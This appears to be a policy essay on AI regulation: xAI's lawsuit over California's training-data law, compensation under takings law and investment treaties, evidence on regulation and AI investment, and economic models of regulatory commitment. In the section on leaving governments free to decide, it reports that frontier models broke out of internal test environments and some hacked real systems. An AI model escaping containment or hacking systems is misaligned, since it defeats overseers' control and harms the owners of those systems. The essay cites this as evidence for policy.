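Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found the trade secret claim too abstract. xAI argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, and xAI can still produce evidence about its own. He therefore did not decide whether California would have to compensate a company for making it publish a real trade secret.

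xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed on 17 March. It asked the appeals court to reverse the ruling on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The company also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes this argument as the greater threat to other AI laws, including SB 53. A ruling about trade secrets would probably do less damage to SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. This exemption makes a claim for compensation less likely, but it also lets developers withhold information that outsiders might need to judge a model's safety.

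### Paying for a secret instead of losing the law

xAI asked the court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. In that kind of case, a state that has made no arrangement to pay can lose the power to enforce its rule. The court in *Philip Morris* struck down the whole Massachusetts statute partly for this reason. In *Monsanto*, by contrast, federal law sent pesticide companies to arbitration to value their secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted that they had to go there before suing. Musser recommends similar arbitration for AI laws, so that a company with a good claim gets money and the rule survives.

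*Monsanto* also shows how a promise can create a claim. For several years, the pesticide statute promised to keep certain data confidential, and the Court protected data that companies submitted in that period. A legislature can avoid giving AI developers the same argument by not promising secrecy. Some scholars think this would defeat any claim over information submitted to the government. Others think the government cannot require a company to give up its property in exchange for a licence.

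A rule that does not require publication avoids most of the problem. For example, a state could require a model to pass a safety test without making the developer reveal how it trained the model. Musser also notes that governments sometimes owe nothing for property they take in an emergency, and that states have more freedom when they protect public health. No court has yet decided how far either principle covers AI safety.

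### What an investment treaty protects

In an investment treaty, countries promise to treat each other's investors in certain ways. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), from a law firm that handles investment treaty disputes, counts at least 2,608 investment agreements in force. Many let a foreign investor bring a claim before international arbitrators without relying on the host country's courts. The usual remedy is money, so a country that loses can keep the disputed rule if it pays.

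An American company cannot ordinarily use an investment treaty against the United States. A foreign company needs a treaty between its own country and the host country. It can sometimes gain a treaty's protection by owning the project through a subsidiary in a third country, but arbitrators may reject the claim if it set up the subsidiary after a dispute was foreseeable. Some treaties also protect lenders and bondholders, so several investors in one data centre may each have a claim.

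Most such claims involve one or both of two protections. The first covers expropriation, which can be indirect, meaning that the investor keeps its property but the state's action destroys most of the property's value. The second is "fair and equitable treatment", which generally requires a state to act openly, avoid arbitrary decisions, and respect the investor's "legitimate expectations", meaning what the investor could reasonably count on when it committed its money.

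A specific promise makes such expectations much easier to prove. Investors know that legislatures change general laws, so a minister's speech about welcoming AI is weak evidence. A letter that guarantees a named company 300 megawatts of electricity for 15 years gives the company a definite commitment and shows that the government wanted the company to rely on it.

Lawyers disagree about whether an absence of rules can have a similar effect. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, suggests that a company that invested where no AI law existed may argue that strict new duties upset its expectations. Hattingh's reasoning about AB 2013 suggests instead that investors in a new and powerful technology should expect new rules. Hattingh's argument is the better one on safety. A developer that had itself warned of catastrophic risk would find it especially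 hard to claim that it expected no regulation.

### A data centre and a limit on training

Foreign-owned data centres are the most likely source of compensation claims over AI rules because they can't move and they depend on the state for permits, water and electricity. If a town cancels one foreign company's permit without a hearing, the company may have a claim against the national government. According to Quinn Emanuel, a pause that applies to everyone, rests on evidence and follows a fair procedure would be much easier to defend.

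No court or tribunal appears to have ruled on a limit on AI training, so this example applies existing law in an untested way. Suppose a foreign company spends $2 billion on a data centre. Three years later, the host country forbids anyone to train a model above a certain size until outside experts have tested the developer's safeguards. The company can still run existing models and rent out its computers, but the data centre is now worth $1.4 billion.

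A loss of 30 percent is probably too small to count as expropriation. The company could still claim unfair treatment, and its chances would depend heavily on what officials had promised. The claim would be fairly strong if they had guaranteed in writing that it could train models of any size for ten years, but weak if they had promised only electricity and a low tax rate. An American developer with the same loss at home would rely on *Penn Central* and would also struggle, because the building keeps most of its value and the limit applies to everyone.

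The country might answer that it acted to protect national security. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* describes two claims over India's decision to cancel a lease of satellite frequencies. The tribunal in *Deutsche Telekom v. India* rejected the security defence. The tribunal in *Devas v. India* attributed 60 percent of the decision to security and reduced the damages accordingly. For the $600 million loss, the country would owe the full amount under the first approach and $240 million under the second.

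Even that defence depends on the treaty's wording. McLaughlin (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, finds existing exceptions too narrow to cover many of governments' reasons for regulating AI. A government that wants to limit dangerous AI training may therefore not know whether it will owe nothing or several hundred million dollars.

### Cigarettes, solar power and a silver mine

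Three completed arbitrations show how widely the results vary.

| Case | What the state did | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) | Enlarged health warnings and limited each cigarette brand to one version | About $22 million | Nothing |
| *NextEra v. Spain* (2019) | Cut the payments it had offered to solar plants | About €398 million | €290.6 million |
| *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017) | Withdrew permission for a silver mine after protests | About $522 million | About $18 million |

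The tribunal in the Uruguayan case found that the country had never promised to keep its tobacco rules unchanged. Given what everyone knew about smoking, a cigarette company could only have expected stricter rules. Spain, by contrast, had encouraged companies to build solar plants by offering generous payments, and its officials had also given NextEra assurances. The tribunal in NextEra's case relied more on those assurances than on the general law.

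Peru lost, but it paid only about what the company had spent, because the mine did not exist yet and the tribunal considered its future profits too speculative. An AI developer might spend $2 billion on a data centre and expect $20 billion in profit from the models it trains there, so the size of its claim would depend mainly on whether arbitrators counted the expected profit.

### Whether the threat of claims deters regulation

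New Zealand is the clearest example of delay. In 2013 its government announced that it would require plain packets for cigarettes, but said it might delay the law until legal challenges to Australia's similar law were over. Philip Morris lost its treaty claim against Australia in December 2015, and New Zealand passed its law in September 2016. Australia kept its law in force throughout.

The threat of a claim can therefore delay a rule even when the claim fails, though one country's decision is not enough to tell how often this happens. Some effects are also hard to observe, because officials may drop a rule before announcing it and leave no public record. Defence costs are easier to measure. Uruguay spent about $10 million defending itself against Philip Morris, and the tribunal ordered the company to pay $7 million of that.

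For AI, the evidence is still mostly opinion. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation supports California in the xAI case, told Transformer that such challenges are costly and could make laws start and stop unpredictably. California has spent money and effort on the lawsuit, but so far it has kept AB 2013 in force, and other large developers have complied.

### For and against paying companies

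Supporters of compensation argue that it makes governments consider costs they might otherwise ignore. If a rule costs a company 50 and benefits the public by 30, a government that has to pay the 50 should drop the rule. Compensation also keeps one company from bearing the whole cost of something that benefits everyone, a principle xAI invokes in its motion. This argument is strongest when officials act against a single company, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

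The first argument works less well for safety rules. In the earlier example, a stricter rule cost the firm 40 and spared its neighbours 60 of harm. If the treasury had to compensate the firm, it would pay the 40 and receive none of the 60. A finance minister might reject the rule for that reason, especially if the harm is an accident that has not happened yet, so a duty to pay compensation can block good rules as well as bad ones.

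Compensation can also lead investors to ignore the risk of tighter rules. Suppose a company can build a data centre for 100 that cools its computers with river water, or for 110 with a system that needs almost none. It sees a 40 percent chance that a drought will force the state to restrict water use, which would add 50 to the cost of the first design. Without compensation, the river-water design costs 120 on average, so the company chooses the other. With full compensation, it builds the river-water design for 100, and taxpayers pay an average of 20. The company saves 10, but it and taxpayers together spend 10 more on average.

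*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) makes a similar argument about owners who build on land the government may later need. The problem is likely to be worse in AI because developers often know more than the government about the dangers of their models. A developer that expected compensation for any future limit on training would have less reason to avoid a business that depended on dangerous training runs.

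The Uruguayan tribunal's approach reduces this problem, because a company that should have seen a rule coming gets no compensation for it. A government can also limit its promises. If it wants to attract data centres, it can guarantee the tax rate and the electricity supply in writing, and state in the same contract that its safety rules may change. The investor would have a good claim if the electricity never arrived, but a much weaker one if the country later limited what the data centre could train.

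## Whether fear of regulation has held back AI investment

Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that companies would invest more if states could not change the rules. No study seems to have measured how much AI investment the fear of state laws has prevented. The best-known number in the debate, $600 billion in federal savings, is mostly a forecast of what AI will add to the economy. Research on European laws in other areas of technology comes closer to measuring how regulation affects investment. Some venture funding fell after a strict privacy law, but funding for crypto companies rose after a law that regulated them in detail.

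### How far AI investment is sunk

A power plant stays where it is built, takes decades to pay for itself and often sells electricity at a price regulators set. AI assets differ in most of these ways.

| Asset | Can the owner move it? | Can the owner sell or rent it out? | Usual time to pay back | Do regulators set the price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | No | Yes, but only as a power plant | Decades | Often |
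| Data centre | No | Yes, to anyone who needs computing | Several years or more | No |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes, but newer chips reduce their value | A few years | No |
| Trained model | Yes, by copying it | Yes, until better models replace it | Months to a few years | No |
| Skilled staff | They can move themselves | No, but the company can stop hiring | Varies | No |

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, rented out unused computing capacity. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for selling its shares to the public, lists the tenant as Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to the contract terms quoted in *SpaceX S-1*, an online discussion of the filing. That comes to at least $44 billion.

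A data centre owner who can rent to a rival has some protection if the government acts against the owner alone, but a limit on training that applied to everyone would also reduce what rivals would pay. Long contracts shift part of this risk to the tenant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, or almost twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic can therefore face hold-up over data centres it doesn't own, because if new rules cut its revenue, it would still owe the money unless the contracts let it cancel.

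Governments are less able to exploit these investments than a utility commission is. If a safety rule raises every developer's costs, developers can pass some of the increase on to customers. A state can restrict the water or electricity that a local data centre uses. But a state law about AI products usually applies wherever the computers are, so a company gains little by moving its chips. Unlike a local electricity company, it can stop selling in that state and keep its customers elsewhere.

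A government that wants its AI industry to keep growing also has a reason to treat developers fairly, because they could respond to unfair treatment by investing less in their next round of spending. Utility commissions had a similar reason for restraint while customers needed new plants.

### Record spending alongside new state laws

*The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2025) cites a projection that Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft would spend more than $240 billion on US capital projects in 2025, over twice as much as in 2023, though some of that is for things other than AI, such as warehouses. By July 2025, state legislators had introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131.

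Venture funding for young companies also grew. Human x AI (2026) puts global funding for AI companies at a record $238 billion in 2025. In February 2026 alone, venture investors put $189 billion into companies of all kinds, according to Crunchbase figures cited in Human x AI.

Companies spent this money while states were free to tighten their rules. Investors in these projects, at least, must have thought the expected profit justified the risk. Lyon and Mayo found that most utilities likewise kept investing after their commission disallowed another company's costs.

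But the laws may have reduced investment even though it rose. If spending grew from 100 to 220 but would have reached 250 without the laws, the totals would show that it more than doubled, but not the 30 that the laws prevented. The boom may also have caused some of the legislation, since states had more reason to regulate AI once companies were selling it to millions of people. Investment and regulation would then rise together even if each new law discouraged some projects.

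The totals are also a poor measure of funding for small companies, which supporters of the ban said would suffer most from differing state laws. Three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo, received 83 percent of the venture money invested in February 2026. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73 percent of the value of global AI investment. If funding outside those deals fell by a fifth, the total would fall by only about 5 percent, and a few more large deals could offset the loss.

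A better test would compare companies covered by a state law with similar companies that were not, before and after the law. Colorado's 2024 law might have allowed such a test if the state had kept it.

### How CCIA reached $600 billion

The trade association CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. It published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) while Republican leaders were trying to add a ban on state AI rules to the defence bill. S&P Global (2025) described the $600 billion as the amount the federal government would save from a ten-year pause in state rules.

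Most of the total, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. CCIA then estimates the extra output in each year up to then and assumes the government collects 17.3 percent of it in tax.

This calculation credits the entire gain from AI to preemption, which implies that AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 if states kept their powers. Yet in the same estimate, CCIA assumes that workers who use AI are already 15 percent more productive, although no federal law overrides state AI rules. If state laws prevented a tenth of the forecast gain, preemption would bring in about $56 billion. CCIA offers no evidence of what share state laws would prevent.

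The method would produce a larger estimate from a more optimistic AI forecast, even if state laws became no more burdensome. CCIA also lists a Goldman Sachs forecast almost seven times as large as Penn Wharton's, and using it would raise the estimate from $561 billion to about $3.8 trillion.

The other $39 billion is CCIA's estimate of what the government would save on consultants, lawyers and other professional services. CCIA assumes that preemption would increase contractors' use of AI by 20 percent, and multiplies this by the 15 percent productivity gain to get a 3 percent saving on $1.3 trillion in spending. This calculation is correct only if an extra 20 of every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 already use it, a 20 percent increase adds only eight, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. CCIA gives no source for the 20 percent and assumes contractors would pass on the whole saving.

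Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had arrived at up to $269 billion.

| Part of the estimate | May 2025 | November 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion | Productivity gain from AI cut from 25 to 15 percent |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion | A different forecast and a different way of adding up the gains |
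| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion | |

The total more than doubled, but not because of new evidence about the cost of state laws. Neither version subtracts the cost of any harm that state laws would have prevented.

### The Cato paper and the estimate for Colorado

Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a more careful argument in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He counts both the output lost now and the products that never appear because a rule discouraged someone from developing them. These losses are real but hard to observe, and Levine does not estimate how large they would be under any particular state law.

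Levine relies on forecasts of AI's benefits and on comparisons with Europe. Venture investment in startups was 165 percent greater in the United States than in the EU in 2023, and the seven largest US technology companies were worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU. He calls European regulation "a key culprit". Regulation may have contributed, but Europe also has smaller capital markets and many languages, and its largest technology companies were far behind before the EU had an AI law.

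Crenshaw cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank, that Colorado's 2024 AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. Nobody can check this projection against what happened, because the law never took effect.

### Venture funding after Europe's privacy law

The EU enacted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. It restricts how companies collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, used deals from January 2014 to April 2019 to study the law's effect on investment. It found 26.1 percent fewer monthly deals in EU ventures relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study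 Finds*. New companies and those that depended on data were affected most.

A fall relative to the United States could have other causes, such as a weaker European economy. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) therefore also compares industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use little. Suppose that, relative to the same industries in America, deals fell by 25 percent in data-heavy European industries and by 8 percent in other European industries. The 8 percent probably had some other cause, so this method attributes only the remaining 17 percentage points to the law.

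They found a 19.2 percent relative fall in deals that had American investors but no European ones. Some of those Americans may have invested alongside Europeans instead of withdrawing. An earlier version of the research, summarised in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), found that such joint deals became much more common. In that version, American investors led 21 percent fewer European deals and put in 13 percent less money, a loss of about $1.6 billion a year, but European investors did not significantly reduce their funding. The fall in American investment also became smaller over time. Jia and Wagman received support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

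This is fairly good evidence that strict rules can reduce investment, but weaker evidence about whether fear that a government will break a promise does too. Between 2016 and 2018, investors knew the law was coming but not how regulators would enforce it, and the first study found a much smaller effect in those years than after enforcement began. Compliance costs therefore seem to have mattered more than the uncertainty beforehand, though some investors may have been slow to notice the law.

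Early research on the EU's AI Act has produced conflicting results. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, so simply comparing investment before and after the proposal could confuse the law's effects with ChatGPT's. In a survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60 percent said they had not. Losing a feature hurts a company, but the answers don't show whether investors withheld money.

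### Share prices

If investors believed that a ban on state laws would make AI companies more profitable, the companies' shares should have fallen when the Senate removed it. Researchers could compare those shares with the rest of the market in the hours around the vote. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) does this for releases of new AI models, but no study appears to have done it for AI bills or votes.

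The effect might be too small to detect. Suppose the ban would have made a company 1 percent more valuable, and investors gave it a 40 percent chance of surviving. The share price would already include a gain of 0.4 percent, which the ban's defeat should erase. Shares often move more than that in a day for no obvious reason. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares in July 2025, and the large technology companies that did had many other businesses.

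### What companies tell their investors

American companies must describe their main risks before they sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026, and that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover threats to its business. The company warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and that officials might enforce rules against it but not its rivals. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists the possible return of export controls and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which might lead customers to delay purchases.

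SpaceX's filing named California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU's AI Act as risks to xAI, as MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports. The filing also warned that SpaceX could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's products, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

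Companies have a legal reason to mention every serious risk, because shareholders can sue over an omission. A warning therefore does not show how likely the company thinks the harm is, or that it has invested less because of it. SpaceX said regulation might lead it to change its AI spending, but gave the same warning about technology, competition and demand. Many of the risks on both companies' lists came from federal agencies or foreign governments, which a ban on state AI laws would not have bound.

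A project cancelled because of a state AI law would be more direct evidence, but CCIA names none in its two estimates. Levine cites a letter in which dozens of small Colorado businesses and startups raised concerns about the 2024 law. Such complaints deserve attention, but a company can blame regulation for a project it would have dropped anyway. On the other hand, someone who decides not to start a company because of a law is unlikely to announce it.

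### Uncertain rules and strict rules

Scott Babwah Brennan, director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, argues that uncertainty about regulation harms innovation more than complicated compliance does. DC Journal, which quotes him, adds that President Trump's order against state AI laws may increase uncertainty because companies can't tell which laws will be challenged. After the order against Fable 5, cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that this reactive style of regulation had a "chilling effect" on research.

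A government can remove this uncertainty by banning new rules or by adopting a clear, strict one. Suppose a company can spend 100 on an AI system that will earn 130 under current rules. It sees an 80 percent chance of a new safety rule but doesn't know what the rule will require. Rebuilding the finished system to comply would cost 40. The company expects to earn 130 − 0.8 × 40 = 98, so it doesn't invest.

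If the government bans new rules, the company invests and makes a profit of 30. If the government instead publishes the strict rule now, the company can design the system to comply from the start. Suppose this adds 15 to its costs. It still invests and makes a profit of 15, and the public gets the safety rule. But if complying from the start cost 35, the company would lose money by investing, so it would stay out. So a clear rule can still discourage investment if complying with it is too expensive.

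Europe's law on crypto companies suggests that detailed regulation can attract investment. Soares (2026) compared European crypto startups with similar companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. The law raised European startups' quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9 percent. Late-stage funding rose by 14 to 17 percent, while early-stage funding did not change significantly. The comparison is imperfect because the other three places were also changing how they treated crypto companies. The European law also gave companies a single licence for the whole EU, so some of the gain may have come from access to a larger market.

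*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites British evidence that financial technology companies raised 15 percent more money after joining a regulatory sandbox, where they test products under a regulator's supervision. The regulator chose which companies could join, so it may have picked some that investors already liked. A sandbox can also relax rules for its members, so the finding supports close contact with a regulator more than it supports strict regulation.

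## Which direction of commitment AI safety needs

People who invest in AI want to know that the rules won't get stricter, while people whom AI might harm want to know that they will if a danger comes to light. A government can't promise both, but adding a danger to the opening worked example lets us compare the benefits and drawbacks of each promise.

### The worked example with a danger added

In the example, a firm can spend 100 on a project that it cannot resell. It earns 130 if the rules stay as they are and 90 if the government tightens them. Suppose the project also has a 0.3 chance of turning out to be dangerous. If it is dangerous, it does 200 of harm to other people unless the government tightens the rules.

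If the government tightens only when the danger is real, the firm expects to earn 0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 90 = 118. It invests and makes an average profit of 18. Nobody is harmed, so society as a whole also gains 18 on average.

If the government has promised never to tighten the rules, the firm is sure to make a profit of 30, but other people lose an average of 0.3 × 200 = 60, so everyone together is 30 worse off. If the government instead keeps strict rules permanently, the firm would earn only 90 by investing, so it doesn't invest and the total is zero.

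| What the government does | Firm's average profit | Average harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightens only if the danger is real | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Promises never to tighten | 30 | 60 | −30 |
| Keeps strict rules permanently | No investment | 0 | 0 |
| Tightens if the danger is real and pays the firm 40 | 30 | 0 | 18, after taxpayers pay 12 |

As before, the promise never to tighten raises the firm's profit by 12 without bringing any extra investment, but now it also costs other people 60. Compensation would give the firm the same security for an average of 12 in taxes, and the government could still prevent the harm. (Investors who expect compensation may take less care, but in this example the firm can't affect the danger.)

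Governments sometimes fail to act. Suppose the government fails to tighten in a share *f* of the dangerous cases. Each failure saves the firm 40 and costs other people 200, a net loss of 160. Since the danger arises with a probability of 0.3, the total becomes

18 − 0.3 × 160 × *f* = 18 − 48*f*,

which is negative once *f* exceeds 0.375. A government that misses two dangers in five therefore does worse than one whose permanent strict rules keep the firm from building at all. The firm has no reason to mind, since its own profit rises with every danger the government misses.

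These figures assume that tightening prevents all the harm and that the government discovers the danger after the firm has built but before anyone gets hurt. They leave out what customers gain from the project. The 0.3 and the 200 are illustrative, not estimates of the risk from AI. If the harm were 2,000, the total would turn negative once the government missed about 3 percent of dangers.

### A promise not to tighten

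The best reason to stop a government from tightening its rules is that rules written early are often wrong. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes how this happened with AI. Several early proposals applied only to models above a technical threshold, such as a set amount of computing power used in training. Developers then found that a further stage of training could teach a model to reason through problems. Many of the thresholds would have missed these reasoning models, even though the models were plainly among the most advanced.

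A promise never to tighten rules would make this kind of mistake permanent, because extending a rule to the models it missed counts as tightening. The example is a good reason to make rules easy to correct rather than freeze them.

In finance, a company has a "real option" when it has the right, but no obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies this to regulators, who can act now or keep their power in reserve until they know more. He argues that when they consider a new rule, they should count the value of that flexibility as well as the rule's immediate benefits. He also thinks they can wait because they already have consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

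This is a reason to wait before passing a law. Like Stout's similar argument, though, it counts against a moratorium, because a moratorium stops states from acting on what they learn. Yet Rinehart supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws a few months later. In the example, the government's power to tighten the rules raises the total from −30 to 18, so that power is worth 48 before anyone knows whether the project is dangerous.

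Rinehart's two positions are consistent if the federal government is the one that should have the option to act. He writes that speculative risks belong at the federal level, and the ban would have left Congress free to act. The ban's value for safety would have depended on how often Congress acted in time. He also argues that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detecting a danger helps only if someone has the power to respond.

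Rinehart is right that companies experience the regulator's option as uncertainty, but in the example the firm still invests. A ban on tightening makes more sense if the government is so erratic that the firm puts the chance of stricter rules above 0.75 and doesn't invest. The total without a ban is then zero, and a ban raises it as long as the harm from a dangerous project is below 100. Many ordinary consumer products could meet that condition, but a frontier AI system that helped someone attack a power grid could do far more damage than its developer would earn from it.

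### A promise not to loosen

A government may also relax a good rule because the companies that pay to comply with it are better organised than the people it protects. Within a month of the governor signing Colorado's AI law, state officials promised to revise it. If companies expect a rule to be relaxed, they have less reason to prepare for it.

Permanent strict rules did badly in the example because complying cost the firm 40. If the firm can design for the rule from the start at a cost of 15, as in the earlier comparison of clear and uncertain rules, it builds, makes 15 and harms nobody. The result under a government that tightens only when necessary is 18 − 48*f*, which is above 15 only if the government misses fewer than one danger in sixteen (*f* below 0.0625). A strict rule that firms can meet cheaply may therefore be better than relying on the government to notice every danger.

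Companies themselves can gain from a rule that nobody can relax. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the creator chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add.

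In a simple case of the model, customers pay only for safety. The creator builds in safety *a*, and the specialist raises it to *b* in the finished product. Each unit of finished safety earns 2, which the companies share equally, so each receives *b*. The creator's work costs *a*² and the specialist's costs (*b* − *a*)². The costs are squared because each further improvement is harder than the last.

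| Minimum safety level | Creator builds in | Finished product | Creator's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the finished product only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 for the creator and 2 for the finished product | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Without a rule, each company stops at 0.5, since it pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only half the revenue that work brings in. If the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.9, the creator can stop working on safety. The specialist must still bring the product to 0.9, and makes a small profit even when it does all the work. The finished product is then less safe than it was without a rule. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring and find it across a wide range of settings.

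The minimums in the last row make both companies better off. Each would do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, but neither can make that promise on its own. Laufer and colleagues describe such rules as a commitment device.

This result depends on the minimums staying in place. If the creator expected the regulator to drop the rule before the specialist finished its work, the creator would save money by building in less safety. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. Companies earn nothing extra for protecting people who aren't their customers, so they may not want a minimum strict enough to protect everyone.

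The warning about weak rules is relevant to proposals to let states regulate only how people use AI. Under the June 2026 federal draft, state rules would have applied mainly to the specialist, while federal duties would have covered only the largest creators, and only for catastrophic risk.

A promise not to loosen rules can also keep bad ones in force. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover more models as the technology advances, eventually including those of small companies that may be unable to comply. Exempting those companies would break the promise. A legislature that makes such a promise may still be able to break it, since even floor preemption leaves Congress free to lower the federal minimum.

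### Leaving the government free to decide

If nobody knows which way the evidence will point, a government might do best to promise nothing. Some of the most important facts about AI emerged only recently. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that several companies' models, including some made by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had broken out of the environments used for internal tests, and that some had hacked into real systems. This came to light only in the summer of 2026, so a legislature writing detailed rules in 2025 would have had to anticipate it.

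Developers change their minds as well. Anthropic supported state laws that require companies to publish their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* now argues that AI is advancing so quickly that transparency is no longer enough and governments need to do more. A government that had promised to go no further than those laws could not now adopt Anthropic's recommendations without breaking its promise.

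Discretion is useful only if the government acts when it should. In an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. In the worked example, a government that slow would miss many of the dangers, even if it had full power to respond to them.

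Courts may also set the rules while legislators wait. In the United States, people can already sue under tort law for wrongful injuries and property damage, and Ball calls this the country's default way of governing AI development. Courts would decide how much care a developer must take. Ball worries that judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first important standards, in whatever case happened to reach them first. Most lawsuits end in a settlement or dismissal, so companies might learn little from them about what the law requires.

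Discretion can also make the government unpredictable, as with the sudden order against Fable 5, and developers then have less reason to pay for safeguards. A promise to follow certain procedures is meant to make the government more predictable, and perhaps more reliable, while keeping its power to respond.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator could limit how fast companies scale up a technology and adjust the limit as it learns. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this policy for a technology that may be beneficial or dangerous. People can learn which it is by using it more widely or by waiting. Wider use may cause irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits.

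The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may be more willing to gamble because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case.

The regulator starts by asking how fast it would scale up the technology if it controlled it directly. Using only what it knows itself, it chooses a scale ℓₜ for each date *t* to maximise

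the expected value of V(ℓ₁) + βV(ℓ₂) + β²V(ℓ₃) + …,

where V is the benefit to society at each date, less any harm, and β is a number below 1 that gives later benefits less weight. The scale can rise but never fall. The regulator makes the answer a legal maximum, so the firm can go more slowly but not faster, and it revises the maximum as evidence arrives.

Suppose a technology can operate at a scale of 1 or 5. Each unit of scale gives society a benefit of 10 a year if the technology is safe, or a harm of 30 a year if it is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is 0.3. Running it at scale 1 for a year reveals whether it is safe.

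| Policy over two years | First year, on average | Second year, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to 5 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Start at 1, then go to 5 only if it is safe | −2 | 26 | 24 |
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting small leaves society worse off by 2 on average in the first year but shows whether it is safe to expand. A firm that suffers only a third of the harm would rather go straight to 5, which earns it 40 on average, compared with 36 if it starts small. The regulator therefore sets a limit of 1 and raises it to 5 only if the first year goes well.

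The regulator needs no outside commitment to keep this policy, because it will still want to follow it after learning whether the technology is safe. If the technology proves safe, the regulator will want to raise the limit, because society would gain another 40 a year. If it proves dangerous, the regulator will want to keep the limit at 1. By contrast, the electricity regulator in the hold-up problem promises a high price before the plant exists and wants a lower one afterwards.

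Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only such policy that a regulator never has reason to replace. If a more complicated scheme charged the firm less as it approached the limit, for example, the firm would have a reason to keep expanding after learning something worrying, and the regulator would want to change the scheme.

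This also shows that option value can support early restraint. Rinehart wants governments to keep the option of regulating later, while a speed limit keeps open the option of stopping the technology before it has spread too far. Option value favours acting early when companies are about to do something irreversible, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The case for acting early is weaker when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours.

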